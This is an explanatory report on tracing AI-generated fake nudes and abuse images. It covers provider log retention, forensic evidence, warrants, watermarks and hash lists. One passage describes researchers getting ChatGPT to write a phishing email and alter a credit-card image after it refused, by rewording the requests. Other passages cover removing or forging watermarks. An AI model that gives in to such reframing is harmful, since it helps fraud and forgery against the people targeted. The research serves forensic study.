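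The records that show who made an image may be split between two companies. In March, the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) sued xAI, Grok's developer, on behalf of three people whose real photos had been turned into CSAM. It alleges that some of this material was made with xAI's image generator through other companies' apps that had licensed the generator. In such cases, the company that runs the app has the customer and payment records, while the model's owner may see only the prompts and photos sent from the app's account. An officer who finds an app on a boy's phone may have to request records from both companies.

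### How long the main providers keep it

The big chatbot companies publish retention periods. In late 2025, their policies and help pages gave the following:

| Service | Ordinary chats | Deleted or temporary chats | What they may keep for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Data needed for legal or security reasons |
| Gemini (Google) | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to 72 hours for temporary chats | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |
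| Grok (xAI) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Data needed for legal, safety or security reasons |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Chats flagged for breaking the rules, for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven |

Companies revise these terms often, and a court can override them, as the order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations did in 2025.

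A "temporary" or "incognito" chat usually disappears from the user's history at once but stays on the company's servers for a while. In a school case, it matters a lot whether that is 72 hours or 30 days. Suppose a boy makes a picture in a temporary chat at 8 p.m. on a Friday and girls report it to their counselor at 7 a.m. on Monday. An officer then has 13 hours to get a preservation request to the right company if the limit is 72 hours, and almost four weeks if it is 30 days.

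Companies keep flagged chats longest, but these may not be the chats investigators most need. A safety check should catch a request for a nude of a classmate, and the service normally refuses the requests it catches. A user who disguises the request well enough to get a picture may leave an unflagged chat, which the company deletes on its ordinary schedule.

Business contracts can leave an AI provider with no record at all. OpenAI's zero data retention agreements do this, except that the company keeps an uploaded image for review if its scanner finds apparent CSAM, according to its developer documentation. If an app with such a contract made a fake nude of an adult teacher, that exception would not apply, and only the app's operator would have any record of the image.

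Encrypted AI chat has a similar effect. Ordinary end-to-end encryption is awkward for a chatbot because the model has to process the prompt to answer it, but providers have found other ways to limit what they can see. Lumo, an assistant that the Swiss company Proton launched in 2025, stores chat histories in a form that Proton cannot decrypt. Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes requests on servers designed to keep Apple's own staff from seeing the data, which is deleted after each response. A warrant served on such a provider could produce account details but probably not prompts. These designs protect people who ask about an illness or a violent husband, but a nudify service could also adopt them.

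### Three levels of access, and an order of decay

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, try to put this kind of evidence in order. They argue that what an investigator can conclude about an AI system depends first on what he or she can reach, and they distinguish three levels:

- **White-box** access means having the model itself, with its weights (the numbers it learned in training), training data and settings. Usually only the developer has this.
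- **Grey-box** access means having the records of how someone used the model, such as logs, prompts and configuration, but not the model. A company that builds an app on another firm's model is in this position.
- **Black-box** access means seeing only what went in and what came out.

They also rank AI evidence by how fast it decays, adapting an older rule that tells examiners to collect the shortest-lived data first. For a nudified image, their nine steps look roughly like this:

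| Step, fastest to decay first | In the case of a fake nude |
|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the AI chips | The half-finished picture, gone within moments |
| 2. The full input as the model received it | The girl's photo, the boy's prompt and any hidden instructions the app added |
| 3. Data in transit | The upload and the download |
| 4. Memory of the server | Whatever the program was handling at the time |
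| 5. Logs | Account, time, IP address, perhaps the prompt and both images |
| 6. Databases the model searches | Usually none |
| 7. Records and memory of AI agents | Usually none, unless an assistant carried out the task |
| 8. The model's weights | The nudify model |
| 9. Training data and history | The pictures the developer trained it on |

Nobody can recover the first four afterwards unless the operator was already recording them. The logs are therefore the earliest evidence a detective can realistically get, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the usual obstacle is that logs may not exist.

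The scheme fits deepfakes imperfectly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun designed it for incidents in which an AI system misbehaves, and their running example is a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. In such a case the investigator wants to know why the system misbehaved, and the weights and training data may show this. A nudify tool does what its user asks, so the police mostly want to know who the user was. They can find that out from step 5 but not from steps 8 and 9. A detective who has only the picture starts with black-box access. If a warrant produces the logs, the detective then has grey-box access, which is normally enough to charge someone.

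Dehghantanha and Homayoun's warning about reproducing results does apply to image generators. These start from random noise, so a detective who types a suspect's prompt into the same service will get a different picture. The provider may also have replaced the model since. They want providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped record of which model version and settings produced a given output. Without one, a failed attempt to recreate the image is weak evidence that the service didn't make it. They describe their workflow as a first scaffold, and nobody has tested it on a set of real investigations.

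### What a computer keeps of a ChatGPT session

If the provider has deleted its copy, the user's computer may still hold evidence. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) simulated criminal use of the app on a Windows 11 PC, then examined the PC with common forensic tools. They asked the app to write a phishing email, change the name on a picture of a credit card, and change the name and salary on an employee's record. ChatGPT refused the first two requests, but complied when they called the email "regular" and told the chatbot that its job was to edit images.

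Researchers copied a computer's working memory before and after removing the ChatGPT app. Both copies contained the text of a bank email with a malicious link. The researchers had not restarted the computer between copies, and a restart normally clears working memory. After they had removed the app and switched the computer off, the Windows registry, a database of system settings, still contained references to ChatGPT. Those references show that the app was on the computer, but not what anyone asked it.

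The network recordings showed the PC exchanging data with ChatGPT's servers, but only while the recording was running, so this method cannot recover earlier activity. The clearest record of prompts, with timestamps and user details, came from ChatGPT's export function, which sends users a copy of their account data. An examiner could get this export with the suspect's login or consent. It comes from the provider's records and will not normally include chats that the user has deleted.

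Kankanamge and colleagues tested an early version of the app on one computer and did not test an encrypted disk, which many laptops now have. They also write that a disk-analysis program recovered chat history, but the results they present from it are file paths and dates. They do not report finding the altered credit card in memory, which would have been the closest equivalent to finding a fake nude.

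### Warrants for prompts

US investigators already ask AI companies for prompts. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported that federal investigators had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user by his prompts, and it believed this was the first such federal warrant. The user, who was suspected of running child abuse sites, had described some of his prompts to an undercover agent, but investigators did not know who he was. They eventually identified him from other things he had told the agent.

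In a later case, the FBI started with a suspect, Simon Tuck, and in January 2026 got a warrant for his conversations with Grok. Tuck is accused of a long harassment campaign against the husband of a woman he exercised with, including false reports that brought armed police to the couple's home. Court Watch and 404 Media reported that, according to the FBI's affidavit, agents received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who "closely resembled" the wife. Tuck also allegedly used Grok to write a complaint about the husband, which was sent to the husband's employer.

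The one prompt the article reproduces does not name her. It describes a blonde woman with long wavy hair on a tennis court, which would fit many people, so it would not have pointed to her if it had come from a stranger's account. The log can connect Tuck's account to the videos, but prosecutors would still need other evidence that he meant this woman. His alleged secret filming of her in his garage may help show that.

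### What xAI reported, and what it allegedly left out

Around the new year of 2026, users of X, the social network owned by xAI, used Grok to undress women and children in photos. The scandal has led to two very different accounts of what xAI does with its logs.

In July xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this is thought to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over its own tool's output. According to Quartz (2026), xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts and used "misleading prompts" to turn non-sexual photos into abuse images. The company wants damages and a ruling that he broke its terms of service. It also wants Harwood to cover its costs if his victims sue it (Techdirt, *xAI, Which Is Being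 Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026).

A company could hardly make those allegations without records that tie several accounts to one man and preserve at least some of what he typed and uploaded. The complaint also gives 2026 totals of 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to NCMEC and at least 244 arrests, or about one known arrest for every 300 reports. The ratio is hard to interpret because one person can generate many reports, some users live abroad, and a company does not hear about every arrest. IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (2026) says that reports helped start the investigation of Harwood.

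The families suing xAI give a different account. One plaintiff, from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a single photo of her at about age 11. She also alleges that xAI sent NCMEC only one tip about her, in February, with none of the abusive images and without the suspect's IP address, even after officials had asked for it several times (Michigan Public, 2026). Her lawyers also claim on Lieff Cabraser's website that by early 2026 NCMEC had found 90% of xAI's reports unusable because they lacked information about the user. xAI did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment.

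Both accounts could be true, because a company that sends tens of thousands of reports can help police arrest 244 people even if most of its reports lack the detail police need to act. US law allows such sparse reports, since section 2258A lets providers decide whether to include the user's IP address or the images. xAI was free to ignore the Wyoming officers' requests for more information unless they had a warrant. Snap's description of its own reports suggests that fuller ones are possible.

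The Wyoming case also gives reason to doubt that retaining more data would solve the problem. If the complaint is right, the company had an IP address that would have led quickly to the man in the girl's own home, but failed to hand it over.

### The British cases that stalled

IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reports that police in Britain have struggled to identify or prosecute suspects in several Grok cases, including that of the campaigner Jess Davies. Its headline states as fact that X failed to hand over information about the users, but the summary attributes the claim that requests went unanswered to the victims. A week later, IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) listed anonymity, platform data and national borders as the obstacles.

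It matters who asked X and how. A platform should be wary of giving a user's identity to someone who writes in as a victim, because a stalker could do the same. The police are in a stronger position, but how they can get data from a US company depends on the offence. A UK-US agreement lets British authorities send orders directly to US providers, but only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and making an intimate deepfake of an adult carries less than that. For lesser offences, police must ask the US government for help, which is slow, or rely on the company's goodwill. US law permits a provider to give foreign police the name or IP address behind an account voluntarily, so X would have had a choice.

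The new British offence did not apply to images that people requested before February 6, which excludes much of this abuse. The older offence of sharing such images still covers those that were shared.

Nobody has a good count of the cases. Greater Manchester Police searched its sexual offence records from December 1, 2025 to January 13, 2026 for the keyword "AI" and found nothing about Grok or X (Greater Manchester Police (2026)). The search would have missed records that said "deepfake" or "edited photo" instead. Avon and Somerset Police, which searched its records for "Grok", warned that keyword results can overcount or undercount cases.

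Ofcom has more power over X than a local detective does. It is investigating whether X broke the law and has sent the company legally binding requests for information. It can fine X for not answering accurately, completely and on time. Ofcom is using these requests for its case against the company, not to identify a particular user.

### Does any law make image generators keep logs?

As Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and requires their providers to keep the logs and report serious incidents. The minimum period for keeping logs is six months. These duties do not cover ordinary image generators, because "high-risk" is a legal category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Act's rules for generators are about marking their output. Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027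 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, do cover image generators. They require providers to put a visible label on AI-made content and a hidden one in the file's data. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider can supply it if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling the content. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the copy. Earlier Chinese rules require such services to verify users' real identities, so the log should lead to a person, not just an email address.

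China's logging rule is clever because it collects records mainly about people who ask for unlabelled images, which are easier to pass off as real. A boy who wants to fool his classmates has a reason to ask for one, but he could instead crop the label off a labelled image and never appear in these logs. The rule also depends on real-name registration, which gives the state a way to identify people who make satirical pictures of officials. A democracy could copy the rule without the identity check, but the log would then be only as reliable as the name the user gave.

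### Operators that hide or keep nothing

All of this assumes that the company responds to investigators. The families in the Lancaster lawsuit still list the makers of the image generators as "John Doe". An operator can register in one country, rent servers in another and take payment in cryptocurrency. It can also delete every photo after processing it, which would be good data protection at an honest company. If the tool is a bot inside a messaging app such as Telegram, investigators may do better to seek the app's records, since the customer needed an account there to use the bot.

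The EU now bans nudify apps outright, along with AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It should make nudify apps harder to find in app stores and advertisements, which may be its main benefit to schoolchildren. It could help or hinder investigators. The law forbids these services instead of regulating how they operate, so they have no duty to keep logs. Operators who care about European law will close and may delete their records when they do. Those who remain will be the least likely to comply with a production order.

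### Models that run on a private computer

Some image models are open, so anyone can download the weights and run them at home. When they do, no company receives the prompt, so none can be ordered to preserve it. The company that released the model has no log of how it was used. According to CyberScoop, an amended version of the families' suit against xAI adds as a defendant Stability AI, which released one of the best-known open image models.

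The evidence is then on one computer, and if police seize it they may learn more than any provider could have told them. They get the model's weights along with the user's files, which is close to white-box access. Two popular programs for running open models, ComfyUI and AUTOMATIC1111's web interface, save the prompt and settings in each image file by default. The settings include the seed, a number that determines the random noise the image was generated from. An examiner with the same model, source photo and settings may be able to regenerate the image almost exactly, which would be much stronger proof than a suspect's prompt history. The computer might also contain a small add-on model trained on photos of one girl, which would be hard to explain innocently.

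The picture that reaches her classmates usually contains none of this data, because messaging apps tend to strip it. A careful user can also turn the feature off or encrypt the disk. As with a phone, police need a suspect before they can seize the computer.

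## Can a watermark or provenance record show where an image came from?

An image generator running on a home computer can save the prompt and settings in the picture's file, but these are usually gone by the time the picture reaches classmates. Some AI companies mark their images with provenance records or watermarks, which can last longer. A provenance record is digitally signed data attached to a file that states how and with what tool someone made or edited it. A watermark is a signal in the pixels that people cannot see but a detector can find.

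Current watermarks and provenance records can often show an investigator that AI was involved in making an image, and sometimes which company's tool was used. The public tools for checking them do not name the user.

### What a signed record contains

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Companies call the records Content Credentials. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a camera that creates a record for each photo. An image generator would go through similar steps:

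1. It writes statements called assertions. These might state that an AI model generated the image, and they can include a small preview of it. They can also list its "ingredients", the earlier files that went into it.
2. It calculates a cryptographic hash of the image, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the picture. It adds this to the assertions, which ties the record to that one picture.
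3. It puts a hash of each assertion into a claim. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, the claim also identifies the software that produced it, for example by name and version.
4. It signs the claim with a private key that only the signer holds.

A checker works through these steps in reverse, in the order that C2PA sets out. It finds the latest claim, verifies the signature and time-stamp, and checks whether the signer's credentials have been revoked. It then compares the assertions with their hashes and checks the records of any ingredients. Finally, it hashes the picture again and compares the result with the hash in the record. If someone deletes the statement that AI made the image, the assertions no longer match the claim, and that person cannot sign a new claim in the company's name.

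A valid record shows who signed it and that nobody has changed the signed picture since. It does not prove that the statements in it are true. For example, if a boy uses a C2PA camera to photograph a fake nude on a screen, the camera will produce a valid record of a photograph.

A provenance record could help a girl show that a nude of her is fake. If the tool listed her clothed photo as an ingredient, meaning a source file, the record would connect the two pictures. It would not show who had uploaded her photo, because the standard fields of a claim identify the software but not the person using it.

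These records are easy to lose, which is their main weakness. Anyone can remove one, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format as ways to destroy them by accident. Platforms may also fail to show users what a record contains. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video to eight social apps, and only one told users that it wasn't real.

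### How SynthID marks a picture

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. OpenAI added Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID, to its images in May 2026 for this reason, and kept its C2PA records because they hold more detail. Google says more than 180 billion items carry a SynthID mark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

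*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google built the image version. After the AI model has finished a picture, a neural network called the encoder adds the mark by making tiny changes to the pixels. A second network, the decoder, learns to recognise these changes. In training, Google edits the images in everyday ways, such as cropping and compressing them, so that the decoder learns to find the mark after such edits. The pattern depends on the picture, which makes it harder to copy a mark from one image to another. Google can also leave some pictures unmarked, such as nearly uniform ones, where a mark is hard to hide.

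The decoder gives a score for whether a mark is present, and it can also read a payload, a message in ones and zeros. In SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, the payload is 136 bits long.

Google's engineers have to decide how high a score must be for an image to count as watermarked. Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing the image's score with those of a large set of images known to be unmarked. If 9 of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high, an unmarked image would score that high about 0.1% of the time, or (9 + 1) ÷ (9,999 + 1). The system can also return no result when the score is unclear.

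### How many matching bits are enough?

Many other watermarks have no separate score for presence. Their detectors read the bits and count how many match an expected code. In an unmarked picture, each bit has roughly an even chance of matching, so a 100-bit mark will show about 50 matches by luck. The chance of 75 or more is

[C(100,75) + C(100,76) + … + C(100,100)] ÷ 2^100 ≈ 0.00000028,

where C(100,75) is the number of ways to choose 75 bits out of 100. That is about three in ten million, which is negligible for a detective with one picture. A platform that checks 100 million unmarked images should expect about 28 false matches.

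The platform can require more matches. If every user has a different code, identifying whose code is in the picture is harder, because each comparison is another chance for a false match. The table assumes ten million users.

| Matches required | Chance that one unmarked picture passes | False matches in 100 million unmarked pictures | Users wrongly matched to one unmarked picture, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
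| 75 of 100 | 3 in 10 million | 28 | 2.8 |
| 80 of 100 | 6 in 10 billion | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 85 of 100 | 2 in 10 trillion | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |

If the system requires 75 matching bits, it would link an unmarked picture to nearly three innocent people. If it requires 85, it would almost never link a single unmarked picture to anyone, but a platform that compared all 100 million pictures with all ten million codes would still make about 240 false matches. A stricter rule also misses more genuine marks. If compression and cropping leave only 80 of the 100 bits matching, a platform that requires 85 will treat the picture as unmarked.

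These calculations treat every bit as a fair coin toss, and Gowal and colleagues warn that real detectors usually do not behave that way. Some bits may lean towards one value, or several may be wrong together, so false matches could be more common than calculated. A company has to measure the rate on real pictures, and it needs millions of them to measure a rate as low as three in ten million.

How much a match proves also depends on how likely the image was to be marked before anyone checked it. Gowal and colleagues set their detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked images, and it found 99.98% of the marked ones. Suppose a platform used those settings to check a million images, of which 1,000 carried the mark. It would flag nearly all of the 1,000, along with 999 unmarked ones, so only about half the flags would be right. If a detective already thought a picture was as likely as not to be marked,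 a flag would raise the odds that it was to about 1,000 to 1.

### Which tool, and which user?

Google opened a public SynthID checker in October 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a way to identify content from Google's AI or its partners' tools. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists the companies covered as Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Users upload a file and learn whether the checker detected a watermark. OpenAI's own checker can also confirm that an image came from OpenAI's tools, which would help a detective decide where to send a preservation request.

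A positive result means a tool made or edited the picture, but it does not show how much of the picture is fake. Someone who used AI only to brighten a real nude photo could end up with a marked image of a real body.

A watermark could in principle identify the user who generated an image. Thirty-three bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number, and SynthID-O can carry 136. Gowal and colleagues describe payloads that distinguish between customers, meaning companies that use SynthID as a service, but they mention numbering individual users mainly when discussing other researchers' work.

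Reading such a number is harder than detecting a mark. SynthID-O recovered 99.59% of payload bits on average after everyday edits. If errors fell at random, all 136 bits would be right only about 57% of the time. In practice, errors probably cluster in the most heavily edited pictures. A company can guard against errors by repeating the number within the payload. Four copies of a 33-bit number would take up 132 of the 136 bits.

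The privacy objection is that the user's identity would travel with every copy. Anonymous commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, warned that companies could put user IDs or locations into such marks, and that the practice might later spread from AI images to screenshots and ordinary photos. That spread is speculation, but the basic concern is sound. A company's log entry stays on its servers until the company deletes it, and police need legal process to get it. A user ID embedded in a satirical cartoon of a president would remain in every copy, and anyone with the right detector and the list of users could find the cartoonist.

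A safer design puts a random number in the picture, and the provider keeps a list of who received each number. Police with a warrant could look the number up, but a stranger with a copy of the picture could learn little from it. The provider can also delete the entry, after which the number can't be traced to anyone. The design would therefore help in a nudify case only while the provider still had its list.

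### What survives sharing

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and seven other marks on 10,000 photographs with 30 simulated edits, including crops, rotations, filters and compression. They set every detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked images on average under the harshest edits. The table compares SynthID-O with two marks from Meta, WAM and VideoSeal 1.0.

| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 |
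|---|---|---|---|
| All types, at random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | about 89% |
| All types, at the harshest setting | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 77% |
| Spatial changes such as rotation, harshest | 99.97% | 76.04% | about 52% |
| Several edits combined, harshest | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 31% |

These are Google's own results for the partner version of SynthID. The test applied the edits in software, so it may not cover everything a real messaging app does to a picture.

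*SpecGuard*, a 2025 paper on a rival watermark, reports that its detector read close to 99% of the bits correctly after people shared marked images on social platforms such as X. Accuracy fell to 85% after a strong blur filter. With a 100-bit mark, 85 matches would still be well above a threshold of 75.

In July 2026, SynthID also helped to expose a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell. The watermark was still detectable after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared them on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. However, hoaxes whose watermarks did not survive would be much less likely to make the news.

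Photographing a screen probably damages a watermark more than taking a screenshot does, because it changes the angle, crop, colours and sharpness together. A student who wanted to show a teacher a picture on somebody else's phone might have no other way to copy it. SynthID-O did well on combined edits, the closest match in Google's test, but those edits don't reproduce the glare and pixel grid of a real screen. Other watermarks may do much worse. Photos of a phone screen are rarely exactly level, and *WARP* (2026), a benchmark that allowed only one false alarm in 10,000, found that many otherwise robust watermarks failed when a picture was rotated by anything other than a right angle.

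Watermarks are less reliable against people who set out to remove them. *WARP* found that having AI redraw a picture removed nearly all trace of many watermarks, although some that the generator adds while making the image held up better. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) warns journalists that people have published tools that claim to remove SynthID. A professional blackmailer may be more likely to try to remove a watermark than a boy sending a fake to six friends.

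Forging a mark could do more harm than removing one. If someone added an AI watermark to a real photograph of abuse, police might wrongly conclude that there was no real child to find. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a provider could also store a compact fingerprint of each image it generates, and accept a mark only if the image matches a stored fingerprint too. Costs and false matches both increase as more fingerprints are stored, so the researchers expect companies to keep fingerprints only for a set period. After that, the provider would have to rely on the watermark alone.

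Signed records and watermarks can also disagree. An image might have a valid record that doesn't mention AI while its pixels carry an AI watermark. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) found that watermarks usually survive ordinary editing, so a checker that reads both can detect the conflict. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app now checks for both.

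### When the checker gets it wrong

Even when a mark is intact, a check for it may give the wrong answer. In January 2026 the news site The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a doctored White House image of a person crying. Gemini first answered that the image carried markers of Google's AI tools, then gave two different answers when reporters asked again.

The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found one way this sort of error could happen. It made a picture of a robot with Gemini and took a real photo of a fact-checker, then made a short video of each. When testers uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the later ones. Google said in July that it had fixed the problem, but anyone checking several pictures from a phone should still start a new chat for each one or use the separate SynthID website.

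In October the British charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector. According to the SynthID website's FAQ, the detector can in very rare cases flag a file that never had a watermark. Rijo found no published accuracy rate for the detector, so an investigator cannot quantify how rare such errors are.

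Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, worries that people may place too much trust in content that appears genuine. A principal who found no mark on a fake nude and concluded that it was real could badly hurt the victim. Neither Google nor OpenAI treats a missing mark as proof that a picture is genuine.

### Labelling laws

Several governments now require companies to mark AI-made content.

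| Place and law | What companies must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | Mark AI output in a form that machines can detect, and disclose deepfakes | August 2, 2026, but December 2, 2026 for marking by systems already on the market |
| California, AI Transparency Act as amended in 2025 | AI providers with more than a million monthly users must put hidden data in their output and offer a free checker | August 2, 2026 |
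| China, labelling measures | Put a visible label on the content and hidden data in the file | September 1, 2025 |
| India, Information Technology Rules as amended in 2026 | Put a visible label on the content and, where technically feasible, permanent data in the file | February 20, 2026 |

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act set the EU's later date for older systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in June, calls for two layers of marking (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). The Commission warns that companies that do not sign the code must show in some other way that they comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

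The EU's duty to disclose a deepfake does not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. A 13-year-old who makes a fake nude therefore does not have to label it, but the company that runs the tool must still mark the output.

From January 1, 2027, California also requires large platforms to detect provenance data and show it to users. This could prevent the data from being lost when people upload a picture. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer buyers a way to include such data in what they record.

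Laws in China, India and California could also help identify the user who made an image, because all three call for some kind of identifying number in the file. In China, the hidden data must include the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Police who found that number could ask the provider to look up the account in its logs. In California, the free checkers must not reveal personal provenance data to the public. That seems sensible, since a victim's lawyer or a detective can ask the company through legal channels.

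### Checking a fake nude

At Sixth Ward, neither a watermark nor a provenance record would have helped on the first day, because no adult had a picture to check. Once detectives had found the images, a watermark could have helped show that AI created them, which is one element of Louisiana's offence. A blurred thumbnail like those Heath and colleagues recovered from an iPhone might be too degraded to carry a watermark.

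A teacher who gets a copy should not upload it to a public checker. If the picture is CSAM, uploading it could be an offence, and the REPORT Act's protection for sending an image to NCMEC does not cover sending it to Google. According to Rijo, Google deletes uploads once it has returned a result but keeps a fingerprint of each file for 24 hours. The police or NCMEC are better placed to run the check.

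Even then, they may well find nothing. A SynthID checker cannot identify images from Grok, the tool at the centre of the undressing scandal in early 2026, because xAI is not among the four companies it covers. People who run an open model at home can leave out any mark. Operators of nudify sites have little reason to add one, and those already ignoring a ban on the whole service will not obey a law that requires marks.

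If one in 20 fake nudes still carried a mark from the tool that made it, finding no mark would multiply the odds that a picture is fake by 0.95, barely changing them. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. It could be even lower, because companies with strong safeguards are the most likely to mark their images and also the most likely to refuse to make fake nudes.

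Provenance records may be more useful on the victim's own photos. If her phone signs the pictures it takes, she could show that the clothed original existed on a certain date and that nobody had altered it. That would strengthen any comparison between the original and the fake. She would need the original file, because the copy she posted on Instagram may have lost its record.

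## Can hash sharing catch an image that is new and soon gone?

A watermark helps an investigator only if the company behind the tool added one, but anyone with a copy of an image can make a hash of it, a short fingerprint that can be shared without the image itself. Platforms can then check uploads against a hash list, which contains the shared fingerprints of known abusive images, and block or report any that match. Hash lists work best against images that circulate for years. A fake nude that six classmates open on Snapchat, and that nobody outside the school sees, is much harder to catch.

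### Two kinds of hash

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, the kind that provenance records use, changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. An examiner can therefore use it to show that two phones hold the same file. But it is nearly useless for finding copies online, because apps compress pictures when people send them.

Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. In a simplified example from Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, a program divides a picture into 25 parts and writes a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. The resulting hash is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Compression moves few parts across the average, so a compressed copy might differ in one digit or none.

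PDQ, a perceptual hash from Meta, works on a similar principle. It breaks a picture down into wave patterns of light and dark, keeps 256 values that describe the coarser patterns, and writes a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for the rest. To compare two pictures, a program counts the bits that differ between their hashes. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 bits, since each bit is as likely to differ as to match. The PDQ specification, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, treats a difference of 31 bits or fewer as a match.

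If the bits really were coin tosses, the chance that two unrelated pictures would match is

[C(256,0) + C(256,1) + … + C(256,31)] ÷ 2^256 ≈ 1 in 10^37.

The hash records the rough layout of light and dark in a picture, and many photos share a similar layout, such as a face in the middle of a pale wall. False matches are therefore more likely than they would be if hashes were random, in which case a platform that compared a billion pictures with nine million listed hashes would expect none. Outsiders can't easily measure the true error rate. Vera Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, points out in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (2026) that independent researchers have no access to the database behind PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash. She adds that nobody has published the method behind the industry's usual figure of one false match in a trillion.

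The table shows how PDQ might treat five pictures when the first fake is already on a list. All the distances except the last are invented.

| Picture | Bits that differ from the listed hash | Match at 31 or fewer? |
|---|---|---|
| The same fake after an app compressed it | 6 | Yes |
| A screenshot of it with a thin border | 24 | Yes |
| A tilted photo of it on someone's phone screen | 80 | No |
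| A second fake that the boy made from another photo of the girl | 120 | No |
| An unrelated picture | About 128 | No |

PDQ is bad at matching images that have been rotated or heavily cropped, so if a student photographs a friend's screen, the new picture may not match the original. The specification also recommends discarding the hashes of pictures with too little detail, which might include a blurred thumbnail.

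### Who makes the lists

NCMEC has shared more than nine million hashes with technology companies and other organisations, according to Wilde. Analysts look at each image to confirm that it shows abuse before its hash goes on the list. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, keeps a similar list. Its analysts add AI-made images that look like photographs, because UK law treats them like photographs. Cartoon-style images go on a separate list, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

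Two other services let victims make the hash themselves. StopNCII is for adults, and NCMEC's Take It Down is for people whose images date from when they were under 18. Victims select the picture on their own phone or computer, which calculates the hash and sends only that. Participating platforms then look for matching uploads. Victims never have to show the picture to a stranger, which is probably the main reason to use these services instead of an ordinary complaint form. The FTC advises platforms to share the hash of any image they remove with one of the two services, so that other platforms can block it.

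Because the image stays on the user's phone, nobody at StopNCII can check it, so a politician could submit the hash of an embarrassing but lawful news photo. The platform has to catch such misuse by having someone look at the matches, and Ofcom has drafted guidance on how many companies should review.

Lantern, run since 2023 by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, lets companies share signals about accounts as well as images. A company that bans an account for sexually exploiting children can share details such as the email address or username. Other companies can then check their own accounts for the same details, and are supposed to investigate before they act. This could help when an offender meets a child on a gaming platform and moves the conversation to an app that deletes messages, because companies can still share the account details even if the pictures have been deleted.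 However, one company's mistaken suspicion can also follow a person to other services, and that person may not know where it came from.

| System | Who supplies the entries | What it covers | Main weakness with a new fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC and IWF lists | Analysts who have seen the image | Child sexual abuse material | An analyst has to see it first |
| Take It Down | The person shown, from her own device | Images of people under 18 | She needs a copy |
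| StopNCII | The person shown, from her own device | Intimate images of adults | She needs a copy |
| Lantern | Participating companies | Accounts and content linked to child sexual exploitation | A first-time offender has no history to share |

Unlike the girls at Sixth Ward, a sextortion victim often has a picture to select, because the blackmailer usually sends the fake to prove the threat is real. The victim therefore has a copy before anyone else sees it and can have it blocked on the platforms where the blackmailer threatens to post it.

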